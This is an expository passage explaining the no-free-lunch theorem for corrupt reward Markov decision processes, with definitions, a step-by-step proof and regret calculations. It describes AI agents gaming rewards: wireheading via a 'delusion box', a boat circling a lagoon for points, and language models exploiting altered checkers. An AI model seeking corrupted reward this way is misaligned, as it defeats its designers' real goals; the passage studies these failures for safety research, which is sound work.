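# The No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Corrupt Reward Markov Decision Processes

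## How to write down a problem with a corrupted reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designers choose the reward and hope that an agent that collects a lot of it will also do what they want. Sometimes the reward that reaches the agent is wrong, because a sensor has failed or because the designers scored something slightly different from what they cared about. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent can learn to do the right thing anyway. Part of their answer is that if the error may take any form, every agent has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst possible. This result is called a "no-free-lunch" theorem, after older results on search algorithms.

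The theorem is about a mathematical object called a corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP). Anyone who wants to apply or dispute the theorem first has to understand how a CRMDP works.

### Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts in discrete steps. At each step the agent is in a state, picks an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain any information about the past that still matters. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

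*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, and then someone has to rescue the robot. The reward is 1 for each can and -3 for each rescue. The best policy depends on how likely the battery is to run out, which the robot can learn by trying.

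In their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat the reward as the definition of the task. They warn designers that the rewards must truly indicate what they want, but they place the computation of the reward outside the agent, where the agent can't change it at will. An MDP therefore has no way to represent a mistaken reward.

Researchers who worried about wireheading, where an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of doing its task, needed a model that allowed such tampering. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put a "delusion box", a function the agent can program, between the environment and the agent's sensors. They argued that a reinforcement learner will set the box to output the maximum reward, 1, once it is confident enough that the box exists. If the agent expects a reward of r̄ without using the box, then using it becomes the better bet no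 later than when the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence passes 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for r̄ = 0.5.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) made the delusion a property of the state by giving each state a function that turns the reward the judge meant to give into the reward the agent sees. In their running example, a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a sufficiently intelligent program works out that it can make its sensors show the maximum whatever the result of the game. Their agent took one action and received one reward, and they assumed that delusion happens only when the agent deliberately causes it. The 2017 paper kept the function, let the agent act over many steps, and dropped the assumption about deliberate tampering, so the same model covers wireheading, bugs, bad sensors and badly chosen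 scores.

### The definition

A CRMDP is a list of six things, ⟨S, A, V, T, R, C⟩:

- S, a finite set of states
- A, a finite set of actions
- V, a finite set of possible reward values between 0 and 1
- T, the transition function
- R, the true reward function, which assigns to each state s the reward R(s) that the designers want the agent to maximise
- C, the corruption function, which assigns to each state s and each possible true reward r the reward C_s(r) that the agent would see there

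The first five make up an ordinary MDP. In state s the agent does not see R(s). It sees the observed reward

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

A state s is corrupt if its observed reward R̂(s) differs from its true reward R(s). A state whose true reward is 1 is therefore not corrupt when a faulty sensor always reads 1.

Some of these choices are matters of convenience. Everitt and colleagues point out that one could list R and R̂ and leave C implicit. Defining rewards on states alone is hardly a restriction, since a reward that depends on the last action can be handled by including that action in the state. In the shorter IJCAI version, they add that they keep rewards between 0 and 1 only to simplify the exposition.

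An agent that knew all six entries would have nothing to learn, so the problem uses a class M of CRMDPs to represent the agent's uncertainty. Whoever sets up the problem specifies the possible transition functions, true reward functions and corruption functions, and M contains every combination of them. Any permitted true reward function can therefore occur with any permitted corruption function. The agent knows M but not which member of M it is in.

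A policy π picks the agent's next action, possibly at random, based on the history of states, observed rewards and past actions. Because a policy can use the whole history, any learning algorithm counts as one, but its input never includes the true rewards.

True rewards do appear in the score. Let G_t(μ, π, s₀) be the expected sum of true rewards up to time t when policy π starts from state s₀ in the CRMDP μ:

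G_t(μ, π, s₀) = E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_t)].

The regret of π is the gap between this and what the best policy for μ would collect:

Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max over π′ of [G_t(μ, π′, s₀) − G_t(μ, π, s₀)].

The comparison policy π′ may be optimal for μ, as if someone had told the agent which member of the class it was in. Regret therefore measures how much true reward the agent loses by not knowing this. Low true rewards alone do not increase regret. If every state has true reward 0, every policy has regret 0.

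The worst-case regret over the class is the largest regret that π suffers on any member:

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) = max over μ in M of Reg(μ, π, s₀, t).

Worst-case regret can be defined without assigning probabilities to the members of the class. The minimax regret of the class is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. A class is learnable if some policy's regret per step tends to zero on every member, so the policy may make mistakes early on but cannot keep making them at a constant rate.

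### The boat and the shower

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a corrupted reward, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets laid out along the course. The game gives no points for progress, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

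To turn this into a CRMDP, let a state record the boat's position, its progress in the race and which targets are standing. The true reward depends on what the designers wanted, such as a good finishing position or a fast time. On the ordinary course, the observed reward roughly matches it. In the lagoon, the true reward is 0 because the boat makes no progress, but the corruption function maps it to a high observed reward. The counter adds up points as its programmers intended, but the CRMDP treats a badly chosen score in the same way as a broken sensor. This is reasonable because the agent receives only the resulting number in either case.

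*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilds the race on a small grid. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A hidden performance function, which serves as the true reward, measures the agent's net clockwise motion over 100 steps. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as many points as going round the track. (The paper writes R for the reward the agent observes, the reverse of the convention here.) Because the points depend on the direction of entry, each state in the CRMDP version must include the agent's last move as well as its tile.

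In a simpler, imaginary example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues model this with a corruption function that maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in all other states. Since every possible true reward produces the same reading in the shower, that reading carries no information about the true reward there.

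### Why this is harder than noise

Most reinforcement learning methods already tolerate noisy rewards. Suppose a state has true reward 0.3 and each reading adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. After 100 visits, the average reading is typically within about 0.02 of the true reward, and more visits bring it closer. Now suppose the true reward in the shower is also 0.3, but the observed reward C_s(R(s)) is always 1. The average stays at 1 even after a million visits, and because the readings never vary, they look more reliable than the noisy ones. The observed reward is a biased estimate of the true reward, and averaging reduces only the variance.

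Bias alone need not ruin learning, though. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of language models trained on rewards from automatic checkers, which give 1 to an answer they accept and 0 to one they reject. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. If these chances depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, then

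E[observed reward | true reward] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × true reward.

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 instead of 0, and right answers receive 0.8 instead of 1. Right answers still earn more on average whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1. In practice, however, one model's training run in the survey collapsed with 30 percent of rewards flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

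The formula fails when the error depends on what the agent does, which can happen in a CRMDP because each state has its own C_s. The observed reward can be too high in one state and correct in a neighbouring one, which can reverse their ranking. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained language models to do decimal sums with a checker altered to accept any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Its share of correct answers, which reached 85.6 percent with an unaltered checker, fell to 0.6 percent by Gupta and Joshi's account. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its arithmetic and put the word in front, and training stalled at 64.3 percent.

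An altered checker that rejected correct answers in a particular format did much less harm. The model switched to another format and ended up about as good as with an unaltered checker. So a systematic error is most dangerous where it makes the observed reward too high, because a learner that maximises observed reward seeks out such states. The boat's lagoon and the robot's shower are both examples.

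### Two rooms

A much smaller problem is enough to show what the agent is up against. There are two rooms, A and B. At each step the agent can go to either room or stay where it is, and its moves always succeed. The only reward values are 0 and 1. The agent observes reward 1 in A and 0 in B, every time. There are four possibilities for the true rewards:

| True reward in A | True reward in B | Corruption that explains the observations | Regret over t moves, always choosing A | Regret over t moves, always choosing B |
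|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 | t |
| 0 | 0 | A reads too high | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | B reads too low | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | A reads too high and B too low | t | 0 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner settles in A. This is the right choice in the top row and harmless in the middle two, but in the bottom row the agent gets none of the reward it could have had. An agent that chooses B because it suspects the readings are backwards does equally badly in the top row, so both policies have worst-case regret t.

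If the class allows every corruption function, the corruption in each room can leave the reward alone, flip it, always set it to 0 or always set it to 1. That makes sixteen corruption functions for the two rooms, and with four pairs of true rewards the class has 64 members. Sixteen of them produce the observations above, four for each row of the table. The agent's experience depends on the transitions, the observed rewards and its own choices, which are all the same in those sixteen cases. It therefore can't rule out any row, however long it explores.

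Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a game for language models on the same principle. A player chooses between two options, and a source reports what each choice paid. Partway through, the reports reverse, either because the two payouts have swapped or because the source has started reporting the opposite of every result. These two cases produce identical logs and correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table. The middle rows cannot occur because the rules let the source reverse everything or nothing.

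### What the model assumes

The definition makes several assumptions, most of which Everitt and colleagues list as open questions at the end of their paper. The agent always knows which state it is in, and there are finitely many states. The corruption function depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time, so a room that shows a reward of 1 today will show 1 tomorrow, whatever the agent does in between. The observed reward also has no random noise, but this assumption matters little, because an agent could revisit each state until the noise averaged out and only the systematic corruption remained.

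Most of these assumptions help the agent. Because there are finitely many states, and the agent knows which one it is in and can reach all the others, it can visit every state and build a complete and exact table of observed rewards. The theorem still applies to this agent, so a lack of exploration cannot explain the result. Real agents often face far more states than they can visit and have to generalise from one to another. Sometimes their information about the state is also unreliable. In another of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues built, for example, a bucket makes dry tomato plants look watered.

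A fixed corruption function can often describe the cases that started this line of work, such as an agent with a delusion box that changes its own reward signal as it acts, if the state is enlarged. If a robot can cut the wire to its reward sensor, the state can record both where the robot is and whether the wire is intact. The fixed corruption function then leaves rewards unchanged while the wire is intact and distorts them once it is cut. In the game that Nik Khah devised, the state would have to record whether the round comes before or after the point at which the source may turn dishonest. Enlarging the state adds to the number of states, and the agent must be able to observe the added detail. A robot that cannot tell whether its wire is intact does not know its state, so the model as Everitt and colleagues wrote it down does not cover that robot.

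## The theorem and its proof, step by step

In the two rooms, an agent cannot tell from its observations whether the top or bottom row of the table applies, so every policy does badly in at least one of the two cases. Everitt and colleagues proved that every class of CRMDPs that allows enough kinds of corruption has this problem.

### The statement

The theorem has two hypotheses:

- The possible reward values divide the range from 0 to 1 evenly: V = {r₁, …, rₙ} with 0 = r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ = 1 and equal gaps.
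- The class M contains every function from states to V as a true reward function, and every function from states and true rewards to V as a corruption function.

Then every policy π satisfies, for every starting state s₀ and every time t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × max over π̌ of Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t).

The left side is the worst-case regret of π, and the maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst policy. So if the worst policy loses 1 per step on some member of the class, every policy loses at least 0.5 per step on some member.

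The hypotheses put no condition on the transition functions. The bound holds even if the class contains only one, so that the agent knows from the start how its actions affect the state. It also holds after any number of steps, and for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power.

For each policy, the class contains an environment on which that policy does badly, but this environment may differ from policy to policy. There is no single environment on which every policy does badly, because the best policy for any given environment has regret 0 there.

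### The mirror environment

The proof starts from any member μ of the class, with true reward function R and corruption function C, and builds a second one, the mirror environment μ⁻. It has the same states, actions, reward values and transitions. Its true rewards and its corruption function are

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The first line turns the true rewards upside down. The second turns them back before applying the old corruption, so the observed rewards stay as they were:

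C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)) = R̂(s).

By hypothesis, the reward values are evenly spaced and the class contains all reward and corruption functions. The even spacing makes 1 − r a permitted value whenever r is, so the class contains R⁻ and C⁻, and therefore μ⁻.

In the top row of the two-room table, A has true reward 1, B has true reward 0, and there is no corruption, so C_s(x) = x. Its mirror is the bottom row, where A has true reward 0, B has true reward 1, and C⁻_s(x) = 1 − x in both rooms, so every reading is reversed. The two middle rows are also mirrors of each other. A sensor that always shows 1, like the one in the robot's shower, has C_s(x) = 1 for every x, and mirroring leaves it unchanged. Mirroring a shower with true reward 0.3 gives a shower with true reward 0.7 and the same stuck sensor.

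### Same observations, same behaviour

Now let a policy π run in μ and in μ⁻. The probability of any sequence of states, actions and observed rewards is a product of three factors for each step: the probability that π picks the action given what it has observed so far, the probability that this action leads to the next state, and a factor that is 1 if the observed reward is the one that state produces and 0 otherwise. Each factor has the same value in both environments, so the policy visits each state at each step with the same probability in both. This also holds for randomised policies, because their action probabilities depend only on what they have observed.

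Everitt and colleagues write that the two environments give the same probabilities to whole histories. This is strictly correct only for the observed part of a history, because their histories also list the true rewards, which differ between the environments. The proof only needs the probabilities of the observed part to be the same.

In the two rooms, "always A" goes to A in both environments. A more careful learner might try each room 50 times, find averages of 1 and 0, and settle in A, and it would also do this in both environments.

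### True rewards that add up to t

Write G(μ, π) for the expected true reward that π collects in μ over t steps. In every state, the true reward in μ and the true reward in μ⁻ add up to 1. Since π visits the same states with the same probabilities in both environments,

G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = E[sum over k = 1, …, t of (R(s_k) + 1 − R(s_k))] = t.

The paper's definition of the return sums from step 0, which gives t + 1 rewards, but its proof sums from step 1, which gives t. This small slip does not affect the proof, because regret is the difference between two policies' returns. All policies start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels in the subtraction.

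"Always A" collects t in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. A policy that splits its time evenly between the rooms collects t/2 in each. Over 1,000 steps, the careful learner collects 950 in the top row and 50 in the bottom row. Each policy's two totals add up to t, so a policy can collect more in one environment only by collecting less in the other.

The same equation links the best and worst policies. Let best(μ) be the largest return any policy can get in μ, and worst(μ) the smallest. The policy that collects least in μ collects most in μ⁻, so

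best(μ⁻) = t − worst(μ).

### From the average to the worst case

The largest possible regret in μ is best(μ) − worst(μ). Let μ* be the member of the class for which this gap is largest. The gap in μ* is then the maximum on the right-hand side of the theorem, so we need to show that every policy π has regret of at least half this gap in some member of the class. The proof uses only μ* and its mirror. In the two-room example, μ* is the top row of the table, and the last two columns give the values per step.

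| Line of the proof | Reason | Always A | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reg(M, π) ≥ the larger of best(μ\*) − G(μ\*, π) and best(μ\*⁻) − G(μ\*⁻, π) | The worst case over the class is at least the worst case over two of its members | Larger of 0 and 1, which is 1 | Larger of 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.5 |
| ≥ ½ [best(μ\*) − G(μ\*, π) + best(μ\*⁻) − G(μ\*⁻, π)] | The larger of two numbers is at least their mean | ½ (0 + 1) = 0.5 | ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 |
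| = ½ [best(μ\*) + best(μ\*⁻) − t] | The two returns of π add up to t | ½ (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5 | ½ (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5 |
| = ½ [best(μ\*) − worst(μ\*)] | best(μ\*⁻) = t − worst(μ\*) | ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½ (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

The last line is half the largest gap, which completes the proof.

The policy π drops out at the third line, so the mean regret over the two environments is the same for every policy. A policy can only change how the regret is divided between them. One that spends a share f of its steps in A has regret 1 − f per step in the top row and f in the bottom row. The mean is 0.5 for every f, and the larger of the two regrets is smallest at f = 0.5. Everitt and colleagues prove the factor of two, though their conclusions describe the result more loosely, as showing that no agent can outperform a random one.

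"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" also applies the result to the house robot. If the robot stands in the shower because the reward reading there is high, it does badly if that reading is wrong. If it bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the wrong one, and the shower may be as good as it looks.

### What the proof needs

Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since a class containing every corruption function leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward. One could reply that real sensors and scoring rules do not fail in every conceivable way, so the theorem may not be relevant to them.

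The proof uses only a small part of the class of environments that the hypotheses allow. It needs one environment with the largest possible gap between the best and worst policies, and a mirror environment with the true rewards reversed and the same observed rewards. The full two-room class has 64 members. If we keep only those where exactly one room has true reward 1 and the readings are either all correct or all reversed, two true reward functions and two corruption functions remain, which give four members. Every policy still has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5 per step on this smaller class.

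The same holds with any number of states. If the class contains every true reward function, two corruption functions are enough for the theorem, one that leaves all rewards unchanged and one that replaces every reward r with 1 − r. Ruling out all the others would not change the bound. An assumption blocks this proof only if it excludes the mirror of every environment with a large gap.

The proof also doesn't need the reward values to be evenly spaced. The mirror only requires 1 − r to be available for each value r, so any set symmetric around ½ would do. Even symmetry is unnecessary if the set is finite and includes 0 and 1. For fixed transitions, the gap between the best and the worst policy is a convex function of the true rewards, because best(μ) and −worst(μ) are each a maximum of linear functions. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so some reward function that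 uses only 0 and 1 has the largest gap, and its mirror also uses only 0 and 1. With V = {0, 0.6, 1}, for example, the proof never needs the missing value 0.4. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reuses the theorem for inferring human preferences and states it for all reward functions with values between −1 and 1, without any grid.

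### A bound for any two environments

Mirroring is only one way to make two environments that look alike to the agent. The stuck shower sensor also produces such pairs, since it gives the same reading whether the true reward is 0 or 1. The paper gives no separate bound for these pairs, but one follows from its proof with a single change.

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be two members of the class with the same transition function and the same observed rewards. Their true rewards may differ in any way. As before, every policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in both. The two returns of a policy need not add up to t any more, so the bound replaces t with the largest sum that any single policy can get:

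Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ [best(μ₁) + best(μ₂) − J],

where J = max over π′ of [G(μ₁, π′) + G(μ₂, π′)].

The mean regret of π over the pair is ½ [best(μ₁) + best(μ₂) − G(μ₁, π) − G(μ₂, π)]. The returns G(μ₁, π) and G(μ₂, π) add up to at most J, and the larger regret is at least the mean, so the larger regret is at least ½ [best(μ₁) + best(μ₂) − J]. For an environment and its mirror, J = t, and this bound becomes the one in the theorem.

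Computing the bound means solving three ordinary MDPs with known rewards. One has the true rewards of μ₁, one has those of μ₂, and the third, which gives J, has the sum of the two in each state. The bound is never negative, and it is zero exactly when a single policy is optimal in both environments.

This gives a test for any assumption that might make the true reward learnable. The assumption fails if two environments satisfy it, share their transitions and observed rewards, and have a bound that grows in proportion to t. No policy's regret per step can then tend to zero in both environments, so the class of environments that satisfy the assumption is not learnable.

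The four rows of the two-room table form six pairs, and only the pair of top and bottom rows gives a positive bound, t/2. The top and third rows, for example, have true rewards of 1 and 0 and of 1 and 1 for rooms A and B. The best return is t in each row, and always choosing A collects 2t across the two, so the bound is zero. The agent never finds out whether B's true reward is 0 or 1, but choosing A is optimal in either case.

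The bound can be positive without a mirror. Suppose the house robot can spend each step in the shower or in the kitchen. The kitchen has true reward 0.6, and the robot knows that the reading there is correct. The reading in the shower is 1, but the true reward is either 1 or 0. The best return per step is 1 if the shower is good and 0.6 if it is not. Summed over the two environments, the true reward per step is 1 for the shower and 1.2 for the kitchen, so J is 1.2 per step and the bound is ½ (1 + 0.6 − 1.2) = 0.2. A mirror would need a true reward of 0.4 in the kitchen with a reading of 0.6, but the robot knows the kitchen reading is correct. Excluding the mirror lowered the bound but did not make the class learnable. If the kitchen's true reward were 1, the bound would be zero, because staying in the kitchen would give the best return in both environments.

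The figure of 0.2 is a little too generous to the robot. A plain mean gives the two environments equal weight, but the larger of two numbers is also at least any weighted mean of them. So for any weight w between 0 and 1,

Reg(M, π) ≥ w best(μ₁) + (1 − w) best(μ₂) − max over π′ of [w G(μ₁, π′) + (1 − w) G(μ₂, π′)].

Putting weight 0.6 on the good shower raises the bound to 0.84 − 0.6 = 0.24 per step. A robot that spends 40 percent of its time in the shower has a regret of exactly 0.24 in both environments, so no better bound exists for this pair. Equal weights are simpler and usually enough to find out whether the bound grows with t.

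The test works in one direction only, because larger groups of environments may still fail when every pair passes. For example, an agent might face three rooms whose sensors are all stuck at 1, knowing that two of the rooms have true reward 1 and the third has 0, but not which is which. Any two of the three possible environments have a good room in common, so the bound is zero for every pair, but no room is good in all three. Averaging the regret over all three environments gives ⅓ (1 + 1 + 1 − 2), so every policy loses at least a third of a point per step in at least one of them.

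### The statisticians' version

Statisticians have long used pairs like these to prove that a problem is hard. Han (2021), in *Lecture 7*, presents the general form, Le Cam's two-point method. Take two possible states of the world, and suppose that whatever one decides, the losses in the two add up to at least Δ. Then every procedure has an expected loss in one of them of at least

(Δ/2) × (1 − TV).

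TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The bound for two CRMDPs is the case TV = 0, with regret as the loss and Δ = best(μ₁) + best(μ₂) − J. Han describes finding the right two points as the main difficulty of the method, but for corrupted rewards the mirror construction provides them.

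One of Han's examples shows how unusual it is for TV to be exactly 0. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options, and its readings are correct on average but noisy, with standard deviation 1. Either the first option is better by some margin or the second is. If the margin is large, the agent soon finds out which. To keep the two cases hard to tell apart over T steps, the margin has to shrink to about 1/√T, which gives a lower bound on total regret of order √T. Over 10,000 steps that is around 100, or 0.01 per step, and the per-step figure keeps falling as T grows. In the two rooms, the data never distinguish the cases, so the margin can stay at 1 however large T is, and the bound over 10,000 steps is 5,000.

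Such proofs are normally harder when a learner chooses its own data. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* that the amount of information the learner acquires then depends on its decisions, which the proof has to track. They build a general method for doing this, which recovers Le Cam's bound and two classical methods that compare many possibilities instead of two. The proof for a pair of CRMDPs with the same transitions and observed rewards doesn't need this method and fits on a page, because no decision the agent makes yields any information about which of the two it is in.

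The same technique works when corruption is limited, but the adversary can then hide less. Han applies it to estimating the mean of a normal distribution when an adversary controls a share ε of the distribution that the readings come from. Han picks two means and a contamination for each, so that the resulting data have the same distribution in both cases. The largest difference between the means that the adversary can hide is of order ε.

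Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, extend the idea to reinforcement learning. In their model, each observed reward has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of being replaced by an arbitrary number. They construct two MDPs that a learner cannot distinguish from the observed rewards, although their optimal values differ by an amount on the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ), where σ bounds the standard deviation of the ordinary noise and γ multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. However much data the learner collects, any estimate of these values has at least a one-in-four chance of an error of that order in some environment. This unavoidable error shrinks as ε decreases, and they give an algorithm whose remaining error also scales with √ε.

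The difference from a CRMDP is clearest when there is no ordinary noise. Maity and Mitra point out that the learner can then recover the true reward exactly by taking the median of its readings for each state and action, because with enough readings more than half will almost certainly be correct. In a corrupt state of a CRMDP, the median is wrong because every reading is wrong.

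## How bad the worst case is, and what "no better than chance" means

Everitt and colleagues loosely summarize the theorem as saying that no agent can outperform a random one, which is a separate claim from the theorem's factor of one half. Whether the summary is true depends on whether "outperform" means on average or in the worst case, and on what the random agent picks at random. The paper does not work through these cases, but the calculations below need only its definitions.

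### On average, every policy ties

Suppose we assign a probability w(μ) to each member of the class and always give an environment the same probability as its mirror, which has the true rewards reversed and the observed rewards unchanged. If the agent knows the transitions, the class is finite and a uniform prior does this. The true rewards that a policy collects in an environment and in its mirror add up to t, so

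Σ w(μ) G(μ, π) = ½ Σ w(μ) [G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π)] = t/2.

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. Every policy has an expected true reward of t/2, half the maximum possible in t steps. A learner with unlimited computing power does no better on average than an agent that always heads for the lowest observed reward. In this sense, no agent can do better or worse than a random one.

An environment and its mirror remain equally likely after the agent updates its beliefs, because both give the same probability to anything the agent might observe. In the two-room example, an agent that starts with a uniform prior over the 64 members and then observes 1 in A and 0 in B is left with four equally likely rows. Each room has true reward 1 in two of those rows.

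But the tie depends on the prior, and a symmetric prior is odd for most real sensors because it makes a sensor that gets everything backwards as likely as one that works. Suppose an agent in the two rooms considers only the top and bottom rows and thinks correct readings are nine times as likely as reversed ones. Always choosing A then has an expected reward of 0.9 per step, and always choosing B has 0.1.

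Worst-case regret does not depend on the prior. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) explains that if a policy minimizes worst-case regret, and that minimum is δ, then no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whatever the true rewards are. This guarantee is more useful when δ is small.

### More states make the worst case worse

Suppose there are n states, and in one step the agent can move to any other state or stay where it is. The agent knows this, and the class contains all true reward functions and all corruption functions.

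In each of n environments, every reading is 0, one state has true reward 1, and all the others have true reward 0. The environments differ only in which of the n states is the good one. The agent observes the same thing in all of them, so the expected number of steps it spends in each state is also the same. These n numbers add up to t, the total number of steps, so at least one of them is t/n or less. If the corresponding state is the good one, the agent collects at most t/n in expectation, while a policy that knows which state is good goes straight there and collects t. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least t(1 − 1/n).

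An agent can achieve this figure by spreading its time evenly, for example by picking its next state uniformly at random each step. If the best state has true reward m, the agent collects at least m/n per step, and an informed policy collects at most m. The gap is at most m(1 − 1/n), which is no more than 1 − 1/n. So the minimax regret per step is exactly 1 − 1/n.

| Number of states | Theorem's lower bound | Minimax regret per step | Regret per step of the worst policy | Average regret per step, uniform prior, rewards 0 or 1 |
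|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column follows from the tie between policies. Every policy earns an average of ½ per step, while an informed policy gets 1 unless all n true rewards are 0, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The average regret is therefore ½ − 2⁻ⁿ, which stays below ½, while the minimax regret approaches 1 as n grows.

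The theorem's bound is tight only for n = 2. Its proof compares one environment with its mirror, and no proof that uses only two environments could give a bound above 0.5 per step. This is because an agent facing two environments that look alike can toss a coin at the start and then follow the best policy for one or the other, so it loses at most half a point per step in each. Proving a bound of 0.99 per step takes a hundred environments.

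With 100 states, the best possible policy has a worst-case regret of 0.99 per step, and the worst possible policy has 1. The factor of one half therefore makes the situation look better than it is, and the guarantee δ is nearly useless.

The reward signal also doesn't help reduce the worst case over this class. The argument above assumed that every reading was 0, but it works for any other pattern of readings, since the class also contains sensors that are stuck at any given value. A policy achieves 1 − 1/n only if it divides its expected time evenly between the states whatever it observes.

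Everitt and colleagues call an environment like these a needle-in-a-haystack problem. In each one, only the sensor in the good state is wrong, so a single faulty sensor is enough for the worst case, provided good states are rare. Suppose instead that k of the n states have true reward 1, the rest have 0, every reading is 0, and the agent knows k but not which states are good. Averaged over all placements of the good states, any policy collects k/n per step, so in some placement it collects no more than that. Spreading time evenly across the states collects exactly k/n in every placement. The minimax regret is therefore 1 − k/n per step. The earlier example with stuck sensors, in which two of the three rooms were good, was the case k = 2 and n = 3. With 90 good states out of 100, the minimax regret is only 0.1 per step. Later in their paper, Everitt and colleagues exclude needle-in-a-haystack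 problems by assuming that high true rewards are common.

An agent that can recognise the needle when it finds it has a much easier problem. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) considers agents that must end an episode in an unknown goal state and see a reward when they do. They explore with a fixed policy until they find the goal, then return to it in every later episode. If the policy ends an episode in the goal state with probability p, the search takes 1/p episodes on average, so the worst goal is the state that the policy reaches least often. Here too, an even spread has the lowest worst-case regret. With 100 possible goals, it finds the right one after 100 episodes on average, and then the regret stops growing. In the haystack above, the agent passes through the good state about once every hundred steps, but it observes a reward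 of 0 there and so cannot recognise it.

### Random actions are not an even spread

In the worst case, no policy can beat a random agent that spreads its time evenly over the states. Many people would take "random agent" to mean one that picks its actions uniformly at random, which is a different policy whenever some states are easier to reach than others.

If the agent in the two-room example has ten actions, one leading to A and nine leading to B from either room, then choosing actions at random puts it in A a tenth of the time. Its regret per step is 0.9 if A has true reward 1 and B has 0, and 0.1 if the true rewards are swapped. Its worst-case regret is therefore 0.9 per step, while an agent that splits its time evenly between the rooms has 0.5. So some policies do much better than this random agent in the worst case. With a thousand actions, only one of which leads to A, the random agent's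 worst-case regret would be 0.999 per step.

Everitt and colleagues use a similar example to examine two common ways of adding randomness to a learner. In their version, one action leads to a state whose observed reward is correct and just below 1, while all the others lead to a state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The learner either takes a random action every so often or gives every action some probability, with more for those that look better. Both methods leave the agent in the bad state nearly all the time, with a regret close to 1 per step. An agent that chose between the two states with equal probability would have about half that regret.

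The problem also arises without any corruption. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) study algorithms that encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for varying its actions. If two of three actions lead to the same state, an agent that chooses uniformly among them reaches that state two thirds of the time. They propose rewarding variety in the next state instead, so that actions with the same result count as one. This gives the even split in the example with ten actions.

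Choosing evenly among next states doesn't guarantee spending equal time in each state. Baram and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the long-run spread, which is harder to estimate. For example, suppose a hall has doors to nine rooms and an agent always walks through a random door. It returns to the hall every second step, so it spends only an eighteenth of its time in each room. If the only true reward is 1 per step in one of the rooms, and the agent could have stayed there, it loses about 0.94 per step. If it stayed in the rooms long enough to spend equal time in all ten places, it would lose 0.9 per step.

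An agent can also do much worse than chance in a particular environment. In one experiment, Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had a true reward of 0.9, one showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and the rest had a true reward of 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning had averaged a true reward of 0.0085. Spending equal time on every tile would have averaged 0.128, about fifteen times as much. In the mirror environment, Q-learning's behaviour would average about 0.99 and equal time on every tile would average 0.872, so the two policies tie only when averaged over both environments.

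### Is the theorem trivial?

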